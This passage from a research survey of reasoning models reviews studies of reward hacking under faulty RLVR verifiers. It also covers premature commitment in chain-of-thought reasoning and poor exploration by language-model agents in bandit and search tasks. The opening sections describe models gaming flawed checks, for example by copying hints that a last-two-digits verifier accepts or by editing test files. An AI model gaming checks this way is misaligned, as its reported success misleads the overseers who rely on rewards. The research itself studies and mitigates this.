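Shortcuts became more common as the tasks got harder, though GPT-5 nano alone accounted for nearly three quarters of them. Helff and colleagues suggest that models fall back on listing when they can't find the rule. This fits the difference between GPT-5, which solved half of the hard tasks and took one shortcut, and GPT-5 nano, which solved almost none and took 184.

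Giving GPT-5 mini more computation for reasoning made it take more shortcuts, but also raised the share of hard tasks it really solved from 8% to 44%. Exploring for longer within its chain of reasoning seems to have helped it find both more rules and more ways around the task.

Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to RLVR because they found none in models they classify as trained without it, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral. However, they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Olmo-3 32B also took no shortcuts, although it was trained with RLVR. Olmo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

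Their training experiment provides firmer evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its verifier and the other with the renamed check. In the copy trained with the original check, the rewards under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward under the original check kept climbing while the reward under the renamed check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. In the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

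Only the verifier differed between the two runs, so the faulty one caused the shortcuts. Fixing the verifier removed them without any change to how widely the model explored. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one kind of task and that larger models might behave differently.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

In many tasks, developers don't have a better check to compare with, and a rising reward can hide the problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness falls while reward rises when

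$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p} > 0$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards shortcuts, and the middle term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. For example, if acceptance rises from 70% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 50% to 60%, the reward goes up but correctness falls from 35% to 32%.

Moya and colleagues also derive when the wrong share grows:

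$$(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here $\bar{s}_H$, $\bar{s}_G$ and $\bar{s}_N$ are the changes to the parameters that would make shortcuts, correct answers and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because common shortcuts contribute more to each update. The first term depends on whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour shortcuts over correct answers. It can be negative enough to stop the shortcuts from spreading.

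In simulations with one-step choices, the outcome depended on how common shortcuts were at the start. When they made up 10% of accepted answers, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on converting six digits into twelve by a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and some of the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. The model had already had supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. The pattern was the same in all five training runs.

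The model had found the intended solution. If its initial success rate of 30.5% applied to every prompt, a group of eight rollouts would contain a correct answer about 95% of the time. Training rewarded those answers but gave copied hints the same reward, and the model ended up copying almost every time. The experiment therefore separates the effect of a faulty verifier from that of a lack of exploration, but not from that of an inherited preference. Fine-tuning had already taught the model the shortcut, which made up 39.1% of its answers before GRPO began.

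Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment based only on the verifier's rewards can guarantee that training won't settle on a shortcut. Training could produce the same record of prompts, answers and rewards whichever accepted answers were wrong, so a change that suppresses shortcuts in one case would suppress correct answers in another. Their proof covers regularisation, which limits how the policy may change, and the same reasoning would apply to an entropy bonus.

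Independent checks on some of the accepted answers can reveal shortcuts that the reward misses. Moya and colleagues used these checks to estimate which parameter changes would make shortcuts more likely, and corrected each GRPO update accordingly. With the same starting point and number of rollouts, correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them, an average of 72 checks per run.

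### Shortcuts that work on many prompts

Whether a shortcut spreads also depends on how many prompts it works on. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model multiplied two digits between 2 and 9, which gives 64 prompts, and answered with one of 100 two-digit strings. In their main experiment, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong string for each prompt. They varied how many prompts shared a wrong string, from one to all 64, without changing the verifier's overall error rate.

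Suppose the wrong string is 17, and the verifier accepts a share $V$ of the model's answers on every prompt. On a prompt that accepts 17, this answer earns a reward of 1, which is $1-V$ above average, so training makes it more likely. On a prompt that rejects 17, the answer earns 0, which is $V$ below average, so training makes it less likely. Because the prompts share parameters, each of these updates affects the others. If a fraction $u$ of the prompts accept 17, and the model gives that answer equally often on all of them, the overall push is roughly

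$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

With $V = 0.6$, a wrong answer that is rewarded on 80% of prompts becomes more likely, while one that is rewarded on 20% becomes less likely. The threshold rises as training raises $V$, so a shortcut can become more likely early in training and less likely later. A real model gives some answers more often on some prompts than on others. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, one wrong string was rewarded on a quarter of the prompts, but those prompts held about 68% of its probability. The pressure against it was therefore much weaker than the simple formula implies.

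Before reinforcement learning, wrong strings made up 12.8% of accepted answers on average. After training with sampled GRPO in groups of eight, that share fell by 10.3 percentage points when the reward accepted each wrong string on only one prompt, and rose by 66.3 points when it accepted the same string on all 64. The share began to rise instead of fall when the same string was accepted on about 27% of prompts.

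Li and colleagues then gave every prompt its own copy of the model, all starting from the same parameters, and trained the copies separately. The number of prompts on which the reward accepted a wrong string made almost no difference. Even when the reward accepted it on all 64, the wrong share fell by 9 points and the copies' accuracy reached 95.9%. This shows that the shortcut spreads from one prompt to another through shared parameters. The shortcut probably became less common within each copy because the correct answer usually started out more likely than the wrong one, and training favours the more likely of two equally rewarded answers.

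A lack of exploration can't be the general explanation. In most of their experiments, including the one with separate copies, Li and colleagues calculated each update from the probabilities of all 100 answers, so training never missed a correct one. Shortcuts that worked on every prompt could still grow, though this depended on the learning rate. At the rate used for the main results, the final wrong share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. At the next higher rate, the wrong share rose in all ten runs.

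The finding affects which verifier errors are worth fixing. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each removed 64 errors. One removed a single wrong string that the verifier accepted on every prompt, and the other removed a different wrong string on each prompt. Removing the shared string left the trained model's accuracy 8 points higher at one learning rate and 38 points higher at another. But their model had only 101,706 parameters, and they had planted the wrong answers during supervised training instead of letting the model discover them.

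### How much does the base model contribute?

Inheritance is clearest in RLVR with a penalty for departing from the base model. Li and colleagues note that the best possible policy under this objective keeps the relative odds of all accepted answers the same as in the base model. In the example with a 20% shortcut and a 1% intended solution, the odds would stay at 20 to 1. With a weak penalty, the model would end up taking the shortcut about 95% of the time, even though training did not favour it over the intended solution. Ordinary policy-gradient updates increase the odds of the shortcut, to about 370 to 1 by the time failures have fallen to 1%.

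*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that a faulty verifier doesn't always make shortcuts spread. It compared training on MBPP, a set of Python problems with weak tests, with training on MBPP+, which adds more tests. Under the weak tests, wrong programs that earned reward were no more common at the end of training than at the start, which suggests that models mostly inherited these shortcuts from their base model. Models improved on their base model with either set of tests.

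*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a different result with models that handle images as well as text. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning from the same fine-tuned starting point. Shortcuts were even more common in the responses where reinforcement learning had raised the reward than in the responses overall. Training therefore strengthened shortcuts as well as preserving existing ones.

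Li and colleagues suggest that studies may disagree because some shortcuts work on more problems than others. A wrong program that passes one problem's weak tests is useless on the next problem, whereas a trick like editing the test file works on all of them. They haven't tested this explanation on full-sized language models, and their own results imply that the wrong programs in the MBPP study should have become rarer, but their frequency stayed flat.

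## Do models settle on their first answer while reasoning?

People often fail to solve a problem because an unsuitable idea comes to mind first. One form of this is the Einstellung effect, in which earlier experience gets in the way of solving a new problem. In the related fixation effect, seeing wrong answers makes it harder to think of the right one. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) tests language models for these effects with puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants sort 16 clues, which include deliberate red herrings, into four groups of four. In one puzzle, "Churchill", "Marx" and "Castro" suggest a group of historical figures, but the solution has no such group.

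The March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved at most seven of 494 walls, and six with no worked examples in its prompt, while the show's contestants solved 285. Alavi Naeini and colleagues then swapped groups between walls, which kept the same clues but broke up the planned red herrings, and GPT-4 solved 59. It solved 471 walls in a third set with no red herrings, though that set also replaced British trivia with dictionary categories. The red herrings made the task harder, but GPT-4 had to answer without reasoning first. Later models write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives them room to discard a bad idea.

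### Continuing from a wrong start

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reasoning model can recover from a flawed start. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B attempt the AIME 2024 problems and collected its wrong solutions. They kept the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens of each solution and had the model continue from each of these prefixes 16 times. Average accuracy fell as the prefixes got longer. Wen and colleagues call this "Tunnel Vision" and conclude that flawed early tokens lock the model into a line of reasoning it can't recover from.

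But almost any model would show this decline, including one that often recovers. Suppose a model opens with method A or method B equally often, and neither opening contains a mistake. It succeeds 60% of the time with A and 20% of the time with B, so its overall accuracy is 40%. Two thirds of its failed attempts began with B, so its accuracy falls to 33% when it continues from the openings of failed attempts.

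More generally, let $p$ be the model's success rate on a problem and $V_n$ its chance of success after the first $n$ tokens of an attempt. If the model continues under the same sampling settings, its average accuracy from the beginnings of failed attempts is

$$\frac{p - \mathbb{E}[V_n^2]}{1-p}$$

This equals $p$ when $n$ is zero. Longer beginnings never lower $\mathbb{E}[V_n^2]$, because they contain more information about how the attempt will end. Accuracy therefore never rises with $n$, and reaches zero when the beginning is the whole failed solution. The direction of Wen and colleagues' result was practically guaranteed, so only the size of the fall could show how much a wrong start reduces accuracy.

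*Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) tested how the first 15% of a model's reasoning tokens affects its accuracy. Wrong beginnings cut accuracy by up to 27.5%, and right ones raised it by up to 20.2%. Adding "wait" or "however" after a wrong beginning, to prompt the model to reconsider, did not reliably help it recover.

A model that detected a bad start could discard it and do as well as it would from scratch, apart from the tokens already used. These models evidently don't do this often enough. But a model isn't told whether its start is good, and discarding every start would lose the benefit of the good ones. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) found a mild version of this trade-off. Models trained to continue from wrong starts recovered from them better, but gained slightly less from right ones.

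The best-controlled evidence of harm comes from grid puzzles. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing et al., 2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 300 Bridges puzzles, in which the solver connects numbered islands. Each prompt included either roughly the first 15% of a correct solution or a path that went wrong at the first move but had not yet obviously broken a rule. With the wrong path, accuracy was 20.8 percentage points lower on Bridges and 11.3 points lower on Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters among mirrors. The model did about as well with the correct beginning as in ordinary testing, so most of the drop seems to come from the wrong path and not from the loss of a helpful hint. However, a model may be less likely to reconsider moves supplied in the prompt than moves it made itself.

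Merely considering a wrong path did no measurable harm. When Maniparambil and colleagues gave the model two wrong paths that each ended in backtracking, its accuracy stayed the same. They also tried telling the model to plan or backtrack, but none of their 11 prompt variants, some of which demonstrated how to recover from a mistake, did significantly better than the original prompt on hard Bridges puzzles.

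Other methods do help models recover. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) shared reasoning between parallel attempts at a problem. This reduced the loss from bad beginnings on a set of AIME 2024 problems from 19.88 points to 7.81 for a 14-billion-parameter model. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a simpler remedy, cutting the text just before the wrong commitment and letting the model reason again. In the cases it examined, models that kept the faulty text tended to rationalise the error. The models could often still find the answer, though less often with the wrong text in front of them, so "inability to recover" is too strong a description.

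### Reasoning along several paths at once

Wen and colleagues' ParaThinker system avoids relying on a single beginning by writing several solutions in parallel. Each solution starts with its own special token and is written without access to the others. The model then writes a final answer using all of them. A learned label for each solution distinguishes tokens that occupy the same place in different solutions. Wen and colleagues trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on about 6,200 problems with six solutions each.

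The table compares it with a single chain of reasoning and with a majority vote, which takes the most common answer from separate attempts. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method and token limit | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path, 16K | 26.1% | 49.2% | 51.9% | 67.4% |
| One path, 128K | 27.4% | 49.8% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
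| Majority vote, eight paths of 16K | 41.0% | 60.4% | 68.8% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker, eight paths of 16K | 48.1% | 63.2% | 68.8% | 77.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from making several attempts, because a plain majority vote achieves most of it too. With eight paths, ParaThinker scores an average of 2.8 points higher than the vote with the smaller model and 0.6 points higher with the larger one. Wen and colleagues report bigger advantages, of 4.3 and 2.0 points, but those figures also include runs with two paths, where a vote is no better than picking one answer at random. ParaThinker could still be useful for tasks such as writing a proof, where there are no short answers to count, but Wen and colleagues haven't tested it on them. The extra training data can't explain ParaThinker's advantage, since fine-tuning the smaller model on the same solutions one at a time slightly lowered its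 accuracy.

The flat results for a single path are weaker evidence of tunnel vision than they look. A limit of 128,000 tokens doesn't make a model keep reasoning after it has finished, so the experiment can't show what the model would do with further reasoning. Parallel paths also need enough tokens each. With a total budget of 8,000 tokens, eight paths had about 1,000 each, and ParaThinker's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 7.9%, compared with 23.5% for a single path.

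### When does the answer stop changing?

Researchers can find out when a model settles by interrupting its reasoning and making it answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence and added text that forced a final answer. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in the answer it gives after $i$ sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

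$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The experiments covered gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The models usually settled on an answer abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the benchmark.

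Many chains did not settle on their first answer. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often favoured one or more other answers with fairly high confidence, then abandoned them. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to go through the same intermediate answers, so parallel attempts may explore less variety than their number suggests.

After the boundary, the models kept checking and expressing doubt, but this rarely changed the answer. To test how much the text on each side of the boundary mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered the same share after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore had some influence, perhaps because the model copied altered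 numbers from it.

If later reasoning rarely changes the answer, a developer could save computation by stopping the model early. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to detect from the model's internal activations when the model had settled on an answer. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b as soon as the probe fired saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning. Waiting for the probe to fire five times in a row saved 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of 6%. In their abstract, Scalena and colleagues report savings of up to 55% with negligible loss. Gemma reached that figure on MATH-500, although the probe fired too early in 16% of chains there and completely missed the point where the model settled in 25%.

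### When an early commitment does harm

Settling early on a right answer only wastes the computation that follows. Settling early lowers accuracy when the answer is wrong and later reasoning or evidence would have corrected it. Suppose a model settles halfway through its reasoning on 100 problems and gets 80 right. If staying open to other answers would have corrected five of the 20 wrong answers and spoiled two of the right ones, settling early reduced the number of correct answers by three, not 20.

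Scalena and colleagues mainly measured the harmless case, in which the model settles on a correct answer, because they kept only chains where reasoning substantially raised its confidence in the correct answer. They also left out problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where it may have settled even earlier.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a question that models usually get wrong. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 rollouts, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times, so 95% of the answers it committed to were wrong. Long reasoning helped only a little, with nine of the ten right answers coming from the 105 rollouts that had reasoning turned on. Reasoning looked more useful in an earlier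 run, but only because a 1,024-token limit cut off many rollouts before they reached an answer.

A model that never takes into account where the car is will answer wrongly however readily it revises its answers, so the error rate alone doesn't show that the model chose its answer before reasoning. To test this, Jo used an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about the first model's activations. Just before Qwen3-8B stated its answer, the oracle read "walk" in 10 of the 16 rollouts where the final answer was to walk, and in 5 of the 6 where it was to drive. On unrelated text, it read "walk" 17% of the time.

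So the same wrong leaning may be present in rollouts that end well, and reasoning can sometimes overcome it. Six rollouts are too few to say how often, and Jo calls the result preliminary. The readings also can't show whether the leaning was there from the start or grew as the model reasoned.

In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied multiple-choice questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly. They measured how strongly the model favoured each option at the start of its reasoning and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of the errors, the model had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint and never left it, and in the rest it settled later. They didn't make the same measurement for right answers, which may settle just as early or earlier, so the figure doesn't show that settling early makes an answer more likely to be wrong.

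These errors generally arose during the reasoning, not from a bad first answer. At the start, the model on average slightly favoured the correct option, with a score of 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong option it eventually chose. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option was ahead by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the model had evidence available that would have changed its answer. They replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how much each option's score changed. At the end of the reasoning, the original image still supported the correct option more strongly than the wrong one the model preferred. They then left the reasoning unchanged but shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while it wrote its final answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across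 six models and five benchmarks.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the change corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers and made 1.4% to 3.4% of right answers wrong, depending on the benchmark. Although most wrong answers stayed wrong, committing to one did harm in some cases, because the model already had evidence that could reverse it.

### Dropping good ideas too soon

A model can also fail by switching approaches too often. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They split the reasoning of QwQ-32B-Preview and versions of DeepSeek-R1 into "thoughts" wherever the model switched approach, which it often marked with a word such as "alternatively". On average, wrong responses contained about five times as many switches as right ones and used more than three times as many tokens.

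This doesn't show that switching causes errors, since hard problems lead to both. Wang and colleagues found that all their models switched more on harder problems. To check whether the abandoned thoughts had been any good, they had two other models read each thought along with the correct answer and judge whether the thought could have led to it. By this measure, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, often near the beginning.

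The judges' mistakes could account for much of that figure. In a test on 90 thoughts, they wrongly approved about 18% of the bad ones. If they made mistakes independently at that rate, a response with ten thoughts, all bad, would have an 87% chance of appearing to contain a correct one. One response that Wang and colleagues describe contains 25 thoughts.

They also measured how much of each wrong response came after its first correct thought:

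$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{t_i}$$

Here $U$ is the underthinking score, $N$ is the number of wrong responses, $t_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $c_i$ is its length up to the end of the first correct thought. If there is no correct thought, $c_i = t_i$ and the response scores zero. In the response with 25 thoughts, the first thought was promising and ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the response scores about 0.95.

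More accurate models did not consistently underthink less. The full DeepSeek-R1 had a lower underthinking score than QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME 2024 (37% versus 65%), but a higher one on the hardest MATH-500 problems (65% versus 58%).

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by making the model switch less. They lowered the probability of words that signal a change of approach, which improved QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on all their test sets without further training. *SmartSwitch* (2025) adds that a model needs to switch when an approach isn't working, and that switching does harm when the model leaves an approach before exploring it far enough to judge it.

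Underthinking and tunnel vision seem to call for opposite remedies, but one response could suffer from both. In its first paragraph, a model might misread a condition of the problem, then try a dozen methods without questioning that reading. Counting the changes of method would suggest that the model explored widely, although every method depended on the same mistake. In other cases the first idea is sound and the model needs to persist with it. A general instruction to explore more, or less, would help with some problems and hurt with others.

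### Branching early or late

A developer who samples several continuations also has to decide where the reasoning should branch. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) compared early and late branching in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, majority votes were more accurate when the reasoning branched early.

One explanation is that late branches share more of their text, including any mistakes in it. Suppose a model opens with a sound approach 60% of the time and always gets the right answer from it, while the other approach always gives the same wrong answer. If nine branches split after the opening, they all agree, and their majority vote is right 60% of the time. If they split before the opening, each branch chooses its approach independently, and the majority vote is right about 73% of the time.

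Early branching can also reduce accuracy. If the sound approach comes up only 40% of the time, branching before the opening lowers the vote's accuracy from 40% to about 27%, because the unsound approach usually wins. But 99% of the time, at least one of the nine branches would be right, so a developer with a reliable way to check answers could find it.

Splitting an answer early also produces more varied continuations. Yang found that a Llama model's average entropy on MMLU fell as its answers grew longer, so a late split often produces nearly the same continuation. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the first word has a strong influence in distilled models. But performance dropped substantially when Yang resampled continuations at either the 25th or the 200th token. Drawing again from the same policy shouldn't lower average accuracy, so the drop presumably came from forcing the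 model away from the continuation it would normally have chosen.

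## Do language model agents gather enough evidence before they settle?

Longer reasoning can correct an early mistake only if the model already has the information it needs. An agent often has to act to get that information, for example by running a test or calling a tool. It can settle too early by acting on a belief that a few more tests would have overturned.

### Giving up on the better arm

The simplest version of this problem is the gambler's choice among slot machines, known as the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the player draws one machine, or "arm", and learns nothing about the average payoffs of the others. Researchers usually score the player by its regret, the reward it misses by not always choosing the best arm:

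$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best arm, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payoff of the arm chosen in round $t$.

Suppose there are two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.6, the other pays 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise pay nothing. A greedy player draws each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better arm pays 0 on its first draw and the worse arm pays 1. The better arm's average then stays at 0 until the player draws it again. The worse arm's average drifts towards 0.5 but never reaches 0, because that arm has already paid once. The greedy player therefore never returns to the better arm, and in every remaining round earns 0.1 less on average than the better arm would pay.

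There is also a 30% chance that the first draws favour the better arm instead, and then the greedy player stays with it for good. A more cautious player who starts by drawing each arm 100 times gives up about 10 points, and even then the worse arm will be ahead about 7% of the time. Greedy play can work well in a short game, but in a long one the losses from an unlucky start keep growing. Average regret is taken over both the lucky and the unlucky games.

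For this reason, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also counted suffix failures in their 2024 bandit experiments. A suffix failure at round $t$ means the player never chooses the best arm from that round to the end of the game. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it reasoned step by step and the prompt summarised its earlier results. These models are now several generations old, but later studies still use the measure and often summarise earlier results in the prompt.

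Agents also abandon the better option when they are choosing between other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated work to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, the agents tended to choose the better peer either almost every time or almost never, and they usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds. The UCB rule, which adds a bonus for neglected options, mostly chose the better peer but still tried the other occasionally.

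### Greedy choices in Gemma 2

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, explore poorly. In 50-round bandit games with ten arms, the smallest model tried an average of four arms and the two larger ones tried 6.5. All three tried hardly any new arms after the tenth round. When they didn't reason before each choice, they tried only about a quarter of the arms.

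Leaving some arms untried isn't always a mistake. With 20 arms and 50 rounds, trying each arm once takes 40% of the rounds. The two larger models had lower regret than UCB in that setting, although they left more than half of the arms untried. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the small number of rounds.

The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever arm appeared most often in its prompt. Given a made-up history that repeated one arm many times, it chose that arm 96% of the time, however low the arm's rewards had been. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but chose greedily instead. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this frequency bias comes from pretraining, which trains a model to continue patterns in text.

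A model can apply a good rule correctly and still not follow it. Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB rule, do the calculation and act on the result. Its calculation identified the right arm 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and the best-looking arm among those it had already tried 58% of the time.

Making the models try every arm once at the start helped more than any other remedy they tested, and it brought the largest model close to UCB. So Gemma 2 could use evidence about the arms but didn't collect enough of it. Models can also be weak at using evidence. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested the two abilities separately, including in games where the best arm depends on other information given in each round. All their models were worse than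 a simple linear regression at choosing an arm from past results. The models were more useful for suggesting what to try when there were many options with meaningful descriptions.

### Higher rewards and more abandoned arms

Training on bandit games can lower regret without teaching an agent to explore reliably. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on games with five arms and 50 rounds, then tested it on 64 games of 300 rounds. One version learned to imitate written UCB calculations through supervised fine-tuning. The others were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the chosen arm's payoff, how close its average payoff was to the best arm's, or whether it matched UCB's choice.

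| Player | Average payoff | Rounds on the best arm | Games that never used it after round 50 | Games that never used it after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 16 | 16 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 4 | 4 |
| Rewarded for the payoff | 1.01 | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| Rewarded for closeness to the best arm | 1.01 | 81% | 2 | 4 |
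| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 5 | 6 |

All the trained agents earned more than the original model, but they all had some suffix failures, while the original had none. The counts are small, so the difference between six failures and UCB's three could easily be chance. Every trained agent also failed far less often than the greedy rule.

The original model wasn't a good explorer either. It chose the arm with the highest average less than half the time in the first 50 rounds, and only 65% of the time over the whole game. Its problem was nearly the opposite of Gemma 2's, because it kept spreading its choices. It avoided suffix failures this way but lost a lot of reward.

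The agent that learned to match UCB shows how greed can enter through training. UCB's bonus is $C\sqrt{\log t / N}$ for an arm drawn $N$ times by round $t$. In its written reasoning, the trained agent nearly always gave a different bonus:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{N}}$$

This version leaves out $t$, so the bonus of a neglected arm never grows. With $C = 0.5$, the value Chen and colleagues used, the UCB bonus for an arm drawn once rises from 0.76 in round 10 to 1.19 in round 300, while the agent's version stays at 0.42. An arm with one bad result can therefore go unchosen for the rest of the game.

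Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward. Late in a game, UCB nearly always picks the greedy arm, the one with the highest average, so an agent can match most of UCB's choices without learning when to explore. The agent didn't follow its own formula exactly and often made arithmetic mistakes. When it departed from the formula, it chose the greedy arm more than 86% of the time.

Reinforcement learning had a different effect on Gemma 2, increasing the share of arms that the 2-billion-parameter model tried by 12%. Adding a reward for untried arms increased it further. The models had different starting points, since small Gemma models tried too few arms while Qwen kept sampling widely. The measures also differed. With two arms, the greedy player reaches full coverage by trying both, but it can still abandon the better one after a single draw.

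### Searching for hidden solutions

In a bandit game, the player gets a reward every round, but when an agent searches for a drug candidate or a bug, often only the best thing it finds matters. It therefore has less reason to stay with a fairly good option. JafariRaviz and colleagues tested this kind of search in January 2026 using three tasks with deliberate traps.

HillSearch is the task with several moderate peaks and one tall, narrow peak. In TreeSearch, the agent explores a branching tree one node at a time. Some branches offer good rewards early and then hardly improve, while others start badly but lead to the highest rewards. In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition that requires four particular switches to be right at once. Getting three of the four right earns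 nothing, so small changes to a guess give no hint of how to meet that condition.

JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with programs a few lines long. In HillSearch, the program makes 80% of its queries across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. In MaxSatSearch, it uses half its queries to try random settings. Each random setting has a 1/16 chance of meeting the repeated condition, so with 24 of them the program has a 79% chance of meeting it at least once.

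The table gives scores as a share of the highest possible reward, for a total budget of 48 queries. The first number in each cell is the score from one continuous run, and the second is the best score from four separate runs of 12 queries each.

| Model | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.39 → 0.57 |
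| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| Simple program, one run | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

In a single run, every model did worse than the simple program on every task. In a failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B explored for six queries and spent the remaining 42 near moderate peaks. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and GPT-5 mini did worse on HillSearch with medium reasoning than with minimal. However, the researchers knew the tasks' traps when they designed the programs, and they ran the full GPT-5 only at minimal reasoning effort.

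Increasing the query budget had a weak and uneven effect. When JafariRaviz and colleagues raised it from 36 to 48 queries, GPT-5's HillSearch score fell from 0.85 to 0.72. Its TreeSearch score rose from 0.58 with 36 queries to 0.77 with 60. Over a wider range of budgets, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 mini both improved more slowly than the programs.

The gain from splitting the budget is surprising because one long run could make the same 48 queries as four short ones. It could also use what it learned from the first 12 to choose the rest, which separate runs can't do. The best strategy for one long run is therefore at least as good as the best strategy for four short ones.

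Splitting helps when an agent wastes the later part of a long run. If a run of 48 queries finds the solution 30% of the time and a run of 12 finds it 20% of the time, at least one of four short runs will find it 59% of the time ($1 - 0.8^4$). Each restart gives the agent a new first guess, much as parallel reasoning does for a mathematics problem. But splitting made no difference for Qwen3-4B in TreeSearch, and it slightly lowered GPT-5's score in MaxSatSearch with three or four runs.

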